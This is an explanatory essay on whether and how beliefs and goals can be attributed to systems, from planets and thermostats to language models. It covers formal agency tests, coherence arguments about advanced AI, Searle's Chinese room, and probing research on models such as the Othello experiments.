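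The reversed explanation is a separate problem. It is about as long as the intended one, since it only adds some minus signs, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. But small differences in length can matter, because the usual way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its program. Ten extra digits would make the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely, although a different programming language might make it the shorter one.

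### Restricting the utilities

Dewey's construction assigns utilities to complete histories, including the acts themselves. If we allowed utilities only for the state of the world at a moment, Saturn could not always be moving to a state with higher utility, because it returns to each point on its orbit about every 29 years. The same restriction excludes the person who pays for a series of swaps that ends with her original cake, if she prefers having more money. If utilities could range over histories, she might still be maximising utility because she enjoys the swaps themselves.

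This restriction is both too weak and too strong. A utility function that gives every state the same number still makes all behaviour optimal, so we would also have to exclude such functions. Even then, the lectern passes, because its behaviour maximises a function that values only its present position. The planner, however, might care about keeping a promise to her guests or about not taking the largest apple. These concerns depend on what happened earlier or on how she acts, and it would be odd to say that having them stops her from being an agent.

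Another option is to apply Dennett's test for real patterns and require the utility function to be shorter than a list of the behaviour. That requirement doesn't exclude Dewey's function for Saturn, because the laws of motion are much shorter than a list of the planet's positions. The function should instead be shorter than the best description that doesn't mention goals. Dewey's function never meets this requirement, because it contains the whole policy.

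Planets are a difficult case for this standard. We can derive Saturn's motion from the principle that, over short stretches, a planet takes the path with the least "action", a quantity that depends on its kinetic and potential energy. Action is a simple function that Saturn minimises, and the principle correctly predicts how Saturn would move after a passing star disturbed it. But the principle is not clearly simpler than the laws of motion. It also takes the end of the path as given, so it does not identify a place that Saturn would reach by another route if something blocked its way.

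Choosing the shortest explanation cannot solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. A good description of a chess program has to mention winning, but we can put this in the reward or in the planner. For example, we could say that the program has no reward and follows the rule "make the move most likely to win". Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting running time as part of complexity, but the odd explanations remain. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour the rule-following explanation, and limiting only the planner's would favour the rational one. Requiring the reward and the planner to be equally complex excludes all three odd explanations, but we could then use one of them for some situations and another for the rest.

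### Predictions and assumptions about people

Prediction is a more useful test when we have seen only some of a system's behaviour. Suppose the new heating makes an indoor picnic worth 8. The cautious explanation predicts that the planner will stay indoors even on the 0.9 day, because 9 − 2 is less than 8. The rule in the last row of the table predicts that she will still go out. If she stays in, we could add a clause about heating to the rule, but the rule would not have predicted her choice.

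The reversed explanation makes the same prediction as the cautious one if we reverse the new value too. To exclude it, we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone wants and when she is making a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

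The intentional stance contains two of them. Dennett starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational, revising this downward where necessary, and he also assumes that they want things like food, comfort and the absence of pain. Both assumptions are needed here. Rationality alone would favour the third row of the table, where the planner never makes a mistake because she wants only to do what she does. The assumption about desires excludes that row, since liking pleasant afternoons is much more normal.

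These assumptions are reasonable for people because we know a good deal about human needs, but we have less reason to apply them to an unfamiliar program. We could look inside the program instead. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that will almost certainly win, although Bob is playing as if his own were better. She might be using an algorithm that estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. Or she might be using one that estimates them from Bob's confidence and calls if she will probably *lose*, because she wants to flatter him. The act is the same, but the algorithms suggest opposite desires. We can infer those desires only if the part labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, so the inside of a program needs interpretation too.

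### Coherent behaviour without goals

The triviality proof also affects an argument about advanced AI. An agent whose choices violate expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people concluded that a capable AI would avoid dominated strategies and so would pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected that avoiding dominated strategies does not imply pursuing goals. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the objection holds for any definition of goal-directed behaviour that excludes some behaviour.

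*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but claims that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour even when they permit it. For example, the person who pays to trade cake for cake could become coherent by learning to value round trips. But if she already cares about food and money, she is more likely to settle on a ranking of the foods, and her choices would then serve her goals better.

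This is a good reply for agents that already care about results, but the twitching robot doesn't, so it has no losses to avoid. We need another reason to expect an AI to care about results, and its training may provide one. If engineers reward a program for winning games, they will tend to discard versions that twitch or trade in circles. Unlike the theorem, which would hold for any program, this argument depends on how engineers train the program.

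An engineer therefore learns nothing about what a game-playing program will do from knowing only that it has some utility function. She learns much more if she can infer a simple goal from the program's past games and that goal also predicts its moves in positions it has not played before. She then has some reason to expect that the program will look for another route to a win if an opponent blocks one.

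## Can a mathematical test tell agents from other systems?

A planet maximises some utility function, so a test for agency must require more than utility maximisation. Several groups of researchers have proposed mathematical definitions with extra conditions, most of them inspired by Dennett's intentional stance. The researchers disagree about whether thermostats are agents, and some doubt that any such test could separate agents from everything else.

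### Reading beliefs into a stored number

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add a condition on beliefs. They assume we know how a system works inside and ask whether we can treat its internal states as beliefs that update correctly with new information.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the chooser cannot see the state of the world. At each step she picks an act, which earns a reward that depends on the hidden state and may affect the next state. She then gets some information about the new state. She wants the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

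Suppose a valley is equally likely to be having a dry season or a wet one. Each morning a barometer reads either "high" or "low", and it reads "high" on 80% of mornings in a dry season and 20% in a wet one. Each day someone lays a table outdoors or indoors, with the usual utilities of 10, 0 and 6. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in a dry season. If she sees "high" and updates by Bayes' rule, her credence rises to 0.8. A second "high" would raise it to 0.94, while a "low" would return it to 0.5.

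A program could store a whole number that starts at 0, add 1 for each "high", subtract 1 for each "low", and print "outdoors" whenever the number is above 0.

| Stored number | Credence in a dry season | Outdoors | Indoors | Program prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 2 | 6 | indoors |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | indoors |
| 1 | 0.80 | 8 | 6 | outdoors |
| 2 | 0.94 | 9.4 | 6 | outdoors |

The program stores no probabilities. But if we translate the stored number $d$ into a credence of $4^d/(4^d+1)$, every change in $d$ matches the update that Bayes' rule requires, and every printed word is the best act given that credence. Biehl and Virgo use these two conditions to define when a machine has a consistent interpretation as solving a POMDP. Some map from the machine's internal states to beliefs must make the beliefs update correctly and the acts optimal. They propose to call such a machine,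 paired with its problem, an agent.

A simple thermostat remembers only whether its last reading was cold or warm. Suppose the room is either always cold or always warm, with equal probability, and the thermometer is right 80% of the time. The thermostat's credence that the room is cold should be 0.8 after one cold reading and 0.94 after two, but its internal state is the same in both cases and can stand for only one belief. Only certainty would stay the same after further readings, and a thermostat that was certain would have no reason to keep switching the heater on and off. The thermostat is therefore not an agent relative to this problem.

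If the room is equally likely to be cold or warm each hour, whatever it was before, only the latest reading matters, and we can interpret the thermostat as having a credence of 0.8 in that reading and wanting to heat the room only when it is cold. We could equally give it a credence of 0.9 and a better thermometer. We could even replace the cold room with a dry day and the heater with a picnic table, because the definition does not compare the problem we attribute to the thermostat with its real surroundings. Biehl and Virgo intend this, because they require a system's beliefs to be consistent, and a system with a wrong model of the world can still reason consistently from it.

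This freedom brings back the triviality problem. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a POMDP whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's own internal state, and whose reward is 1 for whatever the machine does in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine always has correct beliefs about the hidden state and always acts optimally, so even a lectern meets the definition. The definition is therefore informative only when we already have a particular problem in mind, such as when an engineer checks whether a controller handles uncertainty properly. Biehl and Virgo present it as an example of what a definition of agency could look like, and they chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism, including exact Bayesian updating, which most people can't do.

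### A goal for every predictable behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's outward behaviour, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. To attribute a goal and beliefs to the system, they describe an imaginary "teleo-environment" that reacts to the system's actions and sometimes registers a success that the system cannot see. If no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment, we may treat the system as if it believed it was there and wanted to succeed.

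McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic behaviour is the *only* best behaviour in some teleo-environment. They use an environment where any departure from the behaviour makes success permanently impossible, much like Dewey's construction. A program that tosses a coin to choose whether to print "outdoors" or "indoors" cannot be the only best behaviour, because always printing one of the two words would do at least as well. But it has trivial interpretations, such as one where success is equally likely whatever it prints.

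Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system has a 90% chance of success on its first step but cannot tell whether it succeeded. If it did, only act A would bring a second success, and if it didn't, only act B would bring a first. One success is enough, so the system should choose B. An observer who watched only the second step could say either that the system is sure it failed, or that it thinks it probably succeeded and does not care about succeeding again. McGregor and colleagues show that both kinds of description are always available for a system that is optimal without limits on memory or other resources.

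*Formalising the intentional stance 1* concludes that the intentional stance is optional and that there is usually more than one way to take it. The paper aims for a theory that explains how even a thermostat behaves *as if* it were an agent, whether or not it lacks something that a true agent needs. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), also questions whether checking if a system's behaviour is optimal for some task could, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

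The theorem supports this doubt if the test only checks whether *some* goal fits. It does not rule out a test that favors natural goals over contrived ones. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot yet rank interpretations, and they suspect it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does.

They think that limits on a system's resources may help. Suppose a driver lives at the second of two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off at random with a probability of one half gets him home a quarter of the time, and no other strategy does as well without memory. A goal and a limit together can therefore explain behaviour that would look like a series of mistakes in someone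 with a good memory.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do try to tell agents from other systems, by comparing two kinds of explanation. A device explanation lists how the system responds to its inputs. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best act for reaching it. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the device explanations give to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ the average for the agent explanations, with each explanation weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. If the observer starts by thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

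$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In each agent explanation, the triangle's goal was one of the balloons. In the device explanations, each move could depend only on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle, which still allows more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The table shows their results converted into odds.

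| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The detour to the blue balloon did not count heavily against agency because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably not have led there.

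In another trial, the triangle headed towards one balloon, then turned towards another. The agent explanation was much better when Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, but the device explanation was better when they did not. The result therefore depended on what the observer was willing to call an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

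They place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither explanation has much of an advantage. A falling stone is easier to describe with physics, because a desire to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A network trained to play the board game Go is easier to describe by its goal. It may react to each position by a fixed calculation, but describing that calculation would mostly take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

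This method answers the triviality proof by limiting which goals count. In the grid, "do exactly what the triangle did" was not on the list of goals. A more general version would include every goal that a computer could express and give longer ones less weight. But a program that works out how to pursue any goal is a device, so adding it to a goal turns any agent explanation into a device explanation. The agent explanation can therefore never be better by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute. The answer would then depend on what the observer can easily calculate, as Dennett's story about the Martians suggests it should.

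### Would it act differently if its acts had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. They also point out that a single yes-or-no choice gives the method little evidence, because a plain description of that choice is already very short. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its acts affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

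In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being in the right square and a 10% chance of being in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right and 0.3 if it tries to go left.

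If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse starts going left after enough trials to learn this, the mouse is adapting to the effects of its acts. It should also reverse its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

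A thermostat fails this test on its own, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still turn the appliance on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy stays fixed once training ends.

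This captures a real difference between a thermostat and a person, who can change her plans when she hears that the heater is broken. It also explains where the thermostat's apparent goal comes from. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on this idea. The term concerns what a system does, not what it experiences.

A system must have information about a change before it can adapt to it, and it is often unclear what counts as giving it that information. We can tell a person about a new cooler or let a mouse find the cheese for itself. When new heating made indoor picnics better, the calculating program switched to "indoors" after somebody updated its stored value. If that update informed the program, then the program adapted, but if it altered the program, then only the program and its engineer together adapted. Kenton and colleagues need to distinguish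 informing a system from altering it, and for simple programs the distinction seems to depend on where we draw the boundary of the system.

The experiments have been proven to correctly identify who is deciding what, but the proof assumes that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation. It therefore does not show that everything that adapts is an expected-utility maximiser. A person who adapts clumsily to new circumstances may well be an agent in the ordinary sense, but the proof does not cover her.

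### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They take a utility function and use it to predict what the system will do, while allowing that the system may be more or less competent. For a single choice, their model gives each act a probability proportional to $e^{\beta EU}$, where $EU$ is the act's expected utility. If $\beta$ is zero, the model predicts random choice, and if it is very large, the model predicts that the system almost always takes the best act. The score uses the value of $\beta$ that predicts the system best. If $n$ acts are available and $p_\beta(a)$ is the probability that the model gives to act $a$, the score is

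$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p_\beta(a) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The average is taken over the system's actual behaviour, so the score measures how much better the model predicts that behaviour than a random guess does. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that act a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two acts. A mouse that always walks away also scores 0.69, because always missing the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could be given a negative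 score instead.

We can apply the same formula to a thermostat. Suppose a room starts at 15 or 20 degrees with equal probability, and an hour of heating adds 5 degrees. The thermostat turns the heater on at 15 and leaves it off at 20. A utility function that assigns 1 to a final temperature of 20 and 0 to any other predicts this behavior perfectly, so the thermostat scores 0.69, the same as the best mouse.

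If the heater is replaced with a cooler that lowers the temperature by 5 degrees, the same utility function predicts nothing about what the thermostat will do at 15 degrees, because the room ends up uncomfortable whether or not the cooler is on. At 20 degrees, it still correctly predicts that the thermostat will leave the cooler off. The score therefore falls by half, to 0.35. But if we may choose any utility function over final temperatures, we can restore the score to 0.69 by assigning a utility of 1 to both 10 and 20 degrees and 0 to 15. This function represents the thermostat as preferring both 10 and 20 degrees to 15.

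As the example shows, a system's score depends heavily on what the utility function covers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest score if the utility function can depend on the system's own acts. They avoid this form of the triviality proof by measuring goals over other things, such as the state of the world. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its acts cannot affect. But the thermostat's utility function favouring 10 and 20 degrees concerns only the state of the world, so leaving out the system's acts does not remove every contrived goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

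In their experiments, a program had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding a cliff. Its score fell as they made it act at random more often. They then enlarged the goal area in stages and tested a program that was optimal for each enlarged goal. The score for that goal fell as the area grew, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour. The program went to the nearest part of the enlarged area, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one they had given it.

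The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two nearly identical programs can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that checking how a system responds to changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, may help separate true goals from goals that only fit its past behavior. We should therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong thing.

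### Does agency depend on how we describe the system?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They support this by arguing that each property earlier writers had proposed as essential to agency is itself frame-dependent. The thermostat, for example, adapts only if we include its designers, and its score changes when we record the temperature in degrees instead of as comfortable or not.

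The choice of frame can also change how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues consider a common design for AI training in which one part, the critic, predicts how much reward each act will bring, and another, the actor, follows the critic's advice. A detailed model contains two agents, one trying to follow advice and one trying to predict accurately. A simpler model that records only the act, its result and the reward contains one agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. Their method can also wrongly treat a person and a robot as one agent when they share a utility function. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses group agency, drawing on research into when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

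Agency can depend on the frame and still be real. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. Physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other, but nobody has a general rule for converting descriptions of agency between frames. Kenton and colleagues provide a small part of one. If a model leaves out the thing an agent cares about, their method labels that thing's direct causes as the goals instead, so we can predict how the description will change. Without more rules like this, two people who use different frames may not be able to tell whether they disagree.

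### What must a successful agent know about its world?

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues studied what a system's ability to achieve many different goals implies about its knowledge. They proved that if a system succeeds nearly as often as possible at a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, anyone who knows its policy can work out an approximate model of its environment. The model gives the probability that each act will lead from one state to another. It becomes more accurate as the system succeeds more reliably and as the goals require more steps.

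For example, suppose the mouse on the ice can follow instructions, and we ask it to achieve either of two results. It can press a left lever and then slip at most $k$ times in 100 attempts to go right, or press a right lever and then slip more than $k$ times. A mouse that is good at achieving goals will press the lever for the more likely result. If $k$ is 10, it presses the right lever, and if $k$ is 40, it presses the left one. It switches at about 25, so we can infer that it slips about 25% of the time.

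This is similar to using lottery tickets to find the planner's credence in dry weather. But Savage's theorem gives the planner's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong about the weather, whereas Richens and colleagues approximately recover the true probabilities because they assume that the system succeeds.

The theorem gives some support to the idea that very capable systems have something like beliefs. A system could not succeed at all these tasks by following a rule as simple as the thermostat's, because its choices have to reflect how the world responds to its actions. But the theorem assumes that the system can always see the state of its environment, so it does not cover beliefs about hidden facts, such as whether the season is dry. It does not apply to a thermostat, which has only one setting to maintain, and Richens and colleagues show that it fails for agents that look only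 one step ahead. It also cannot show what the system wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals.

Recovering a model from a policy does not show that the system stores one or uses it to decide. An enormous table that listed the right act for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the slip rate from it too. Fodor would deny that the table believes anything about the ice, because it contains no symbol for slipping. Dennett would care more that we can predict what the table will do by treating it as knowing about the ice.

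## Can a program that only manipulates symbols believe or want anything?

The sceptic on LessWrong complained that people can only write down procedures that rearrange symbols, whatever the symbols may mean. The philosopher John Searle had already built a famous argument on a similar idea in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that running a program is never enough by itself to give a machine understanding, beliefs or desires. If he is right, the program that calculates with the number 0.7 has no beliefs about the weather, and making it longer would not give it any.

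### The Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could draw conclusions of this kind. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called strong AI.

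John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with some Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to pass out of the room when other shapes come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming shapes stories and questions, and call the shapes he sends back answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people also pass him stories in English, and he answers questions about those because he understands them. With the Chinese, he does everything a computer running a program does and understands nothing, so he concludes that the computer understands nothing either.

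The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program consists only of rules for rearranging symbols by their form, which is syntax.
2. Beliefs and desires are about things, so they have meaning, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having beliefs or desires.

*Searle*, a set of course notes on the argument from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, defends the third premise on the ground that the same syntax can have endlessly many meanings. For example, the calculating program's numbers could just as well describe a gambler choosing between a certain 6 and a 70% chance of winning 10 on a horse.

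Searle regarded brains as machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he denied that a program supplies those powers, since the same program could run on a set of water pipes. He compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm on a computer, which nobody expects to leave us drenched. A computer that simulates an adding machine, however, produces real sums, so the force of his comparison depends on whether belief is more like rain or more like addition.

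### Could the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand something too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

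A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now contains two systems. We get a good answer if we ask him in Chinese what a hamburger is, but he can't tell us in English what the Chinese symbol for it means. Searle replied that the Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another. The two sides disagree about whether that is true, and Searle in turn accused his opponents of assuming that the system understands. The room shows that good answers don't prove understanding, but not that the system lacks it, because a system can have abilities that its parts lack.

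The robot reply imagines the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that rearranging symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and sending out others that move the legs. He doesn't know that the symbols do this, and he still learns no Chinese. His answer again depends on looking for understanding in the man. Someone who thinks that symbols get their meaning from their causes will look at the connection between the camera and the symbols, which exists whether or not the man knows about it.

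A Chinese speaker's neurons don't understand Chinese. Each one responds to chemical signals in the same way whether they concern hamburgers or the weather. If she understands Chinese although none of her neurons does, the man's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence about whether the room understands it. Some of Searle's critics went further and imagined a program that simulates every firing of her neurons as she reads. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He found it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand anything.

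Searle thought that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the causal properties that produce understanding. He did not say what those properties are, and considered it an empirical question whether anything besides a brain has them. His position is hard to apply because we can't check whether a computer has these properties until somebody finds out what neurons have that valves lack. Searle admitted that he would attribute beliefs to a robot that behaved just like us, but only until he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

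### Does physics settle which program a machine runs?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the computer runs a program and denies only that this gives its symbols meaning. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he also questioned whether running a program is a physical fact about a machine. According to an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the Chinese room shows that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and the later argument shows that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

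A common component of computer chips outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If engineers count a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, the component computes "and". If they count high as 0 and low as 1, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same component computes "or". The voltages are physical facts, but someone has to choose which voltage counts as 1. Searle thought this freedom has no limit. He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

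If he is right, running a program cannot be what makes something an agent, unless being an agent also depends on who is looking. But the chip example supports a much weaker conclusion than his claim about the wall. Both descriptions of the chip require its output to depend on its inputs in one particular way, however we label them, so the claim about the wall needs a further argument.

### A garden sign and a warm rock

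Hilary Putnam gave such an argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). According to the philosopher Shagrir, Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning any object exposed to outside influences, realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine that we describe only by a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them.

A garden gate sign that flips between "outdoors" and "indoors" every minute is an automaton with two states, each of which leads to the other. The table compares it with a rock warming in the sun.

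| Time | Sign | Temperature of the rock | Our label for the rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | outdoors | 20.0° | outdoors |
| 12:01 | indoors | 20.1° | indoors |
| 12:02 | outdoors | 20.2° | outdoors |
| 12:03 | indoors | 20.3° | indoors |

We have defined the rock as "outdoors" at 20.0° or 20.2° and "indoors" at 20.1° or 20.3°. With these labels, the rock goes through the same states as the sign. Putnam's proof extends this labeling to any automaton and any stretch of time. It assumes that an object exposed to its surroundings never returns to exactly the same physical condition, so there is always a new condition to label.

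Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system that matches an automaton once implements it only if it would also have followed the automaton's rule in circumstances that never arose. If someone had turned the sign back to "outdoors" by hand at 12:01, it would have shown "indoors" at 12:02. But if a cloud had kept the rock at 20.1° for an extra minute, the rock would have gone from "indoors" to "indoors", which the rule forbids. If it had cooled to 19.8°, it would have had no label.

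This requirement excludes the rock but not a good clock, which reaches a new reading every minute whatever happens around it. If the clock also had a dial to set its starting state, we could label its readings to match any automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers therefore required internal structure as well. When a program's state has several parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the machine, and those parts of the machine must affect one another as the program specifies.

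The calculating program meets this condition because it stores each utility in a separate place, and changing one of them can change what it prints. The rock, the clock and the threshold program have no parts that work like this, although the threshold program prints the same words as the calculating program. On Chalmers's account, then, calculating expected utilities differs physically from only appearing to.

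Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. He denied that what the automaton *would* have done with other inputs could make a difference to its mind, because those steps never happen. This argument has some force for conscious experience, which seems to depend on what actually happens in a brain, but much less for belief. Someone who believes that the day will be dry is disposed to be surprised by rain, even if none falls.

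Shagrir argued that even under Chalmers's conditions, a single system might implement several complicated automata at once. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, that system might have several minds. This is a reason to doubt that implementation is enough, but it doesn't revive the claim that a rock implements every finite automaton.

Chalmers has a good answer to the claim that anything runs any program. An observer can choose whether to call a component "and" or "or", but not how its voltages would respond to different inputs. This answer doesn't refute the Chinese room argument, though, because the man in the room really does implement the program. He would have followed different rules if he had been given different questions.

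### Is the agent the algorithm or the machine?

An algorithm is an abstract object, like a number. Unlike the algorithm, the machine that runs it has a location, uses electricity, prints output, and can overheat or run out of memory. The word "agent" could name either the algorithm or the machine.

Suppose two laptops run the calculating program in different valleys. One receives a forecast of 0.7 and prints "outdoors", while the other receives 0.4 and prints "indoors". If "agent" means the algorithm, there is only one agent, and it has no forecast of its own, because the algorithm only specifies what to print for each possible forecast. If "agent" means the running machine, there are two agents, and they disagree about the weather. Beliefs that change with the evidence must belong to a machine, or to a particular run of the program on it.

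Some decision theorists ask us to imagine *being* an algorithm. We can take this as a reminder that all machines running the same algorithm on the same data will give the same output. Timeless decision theory requires the outputs to match, whether or not the algorithm itself wants anything.

Searle would not let "agent" name the algorithm either. He complained that strong AI is about programs, and that only machines can think.

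### Looking for beliefs inside a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Training adjusts billions of stored numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. As the model reads a text, it uses the weights to compute other numbers, called activations. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words like "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are, and advised people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

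Knowing how a program works could also help us decide whether the words "believe" and "want" apply to it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen will achieve it. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because the same concepts of rain and picnics could be active in a system that expects rain at the picnic and in one that is trying to prevent it.

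He would look for two kinds of evidence that an internal state represents rain. The state should carry information about rain, meaning it varies with whether it is raining. The system should also use the state in a way that suits rain, for instance by recommending umbrellas.

An experiment with the board game Othello provides evidence both that a model contains information about the board and that it uses that information. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's activations, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This is evidence that the model contains the information but not that it uses it, because a powerful probe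 might reconstruct the board from activations that only record the moves. To test for use, the researchers altered the activations that represented particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, rely heavily on this experiment. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. On their account, a model's internal states carry information, affect what the model does, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and were produced by a process of selection, in this case training.

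Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a result that comes close to the credences of decision theory. Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks of the same type on sequences that depended on a process's hidden states, much as the barometer readings depend on whether a valley is having a dry season. The networks' activations formed the same geometric pattern as the credences that Bayes' rule would assign to the hidden states.

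Searle would say that all this is just more syntax, and that only the researchers take the activations to be about a board. This is fairly convincing for Othello, because the activations would fit any game with the same structure. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of grammar. But they point out that cats cause people to write about them, and that this writing shapes the model's activations for words like "cat". Engineers have also put the robot reply into practice by connecting a language model to a robot arm that can find and pick up a bag of crisps on request. Some language models therefore now have the causal connections on which meaning may depend, though Searle had already rejected such connections as insufficient.

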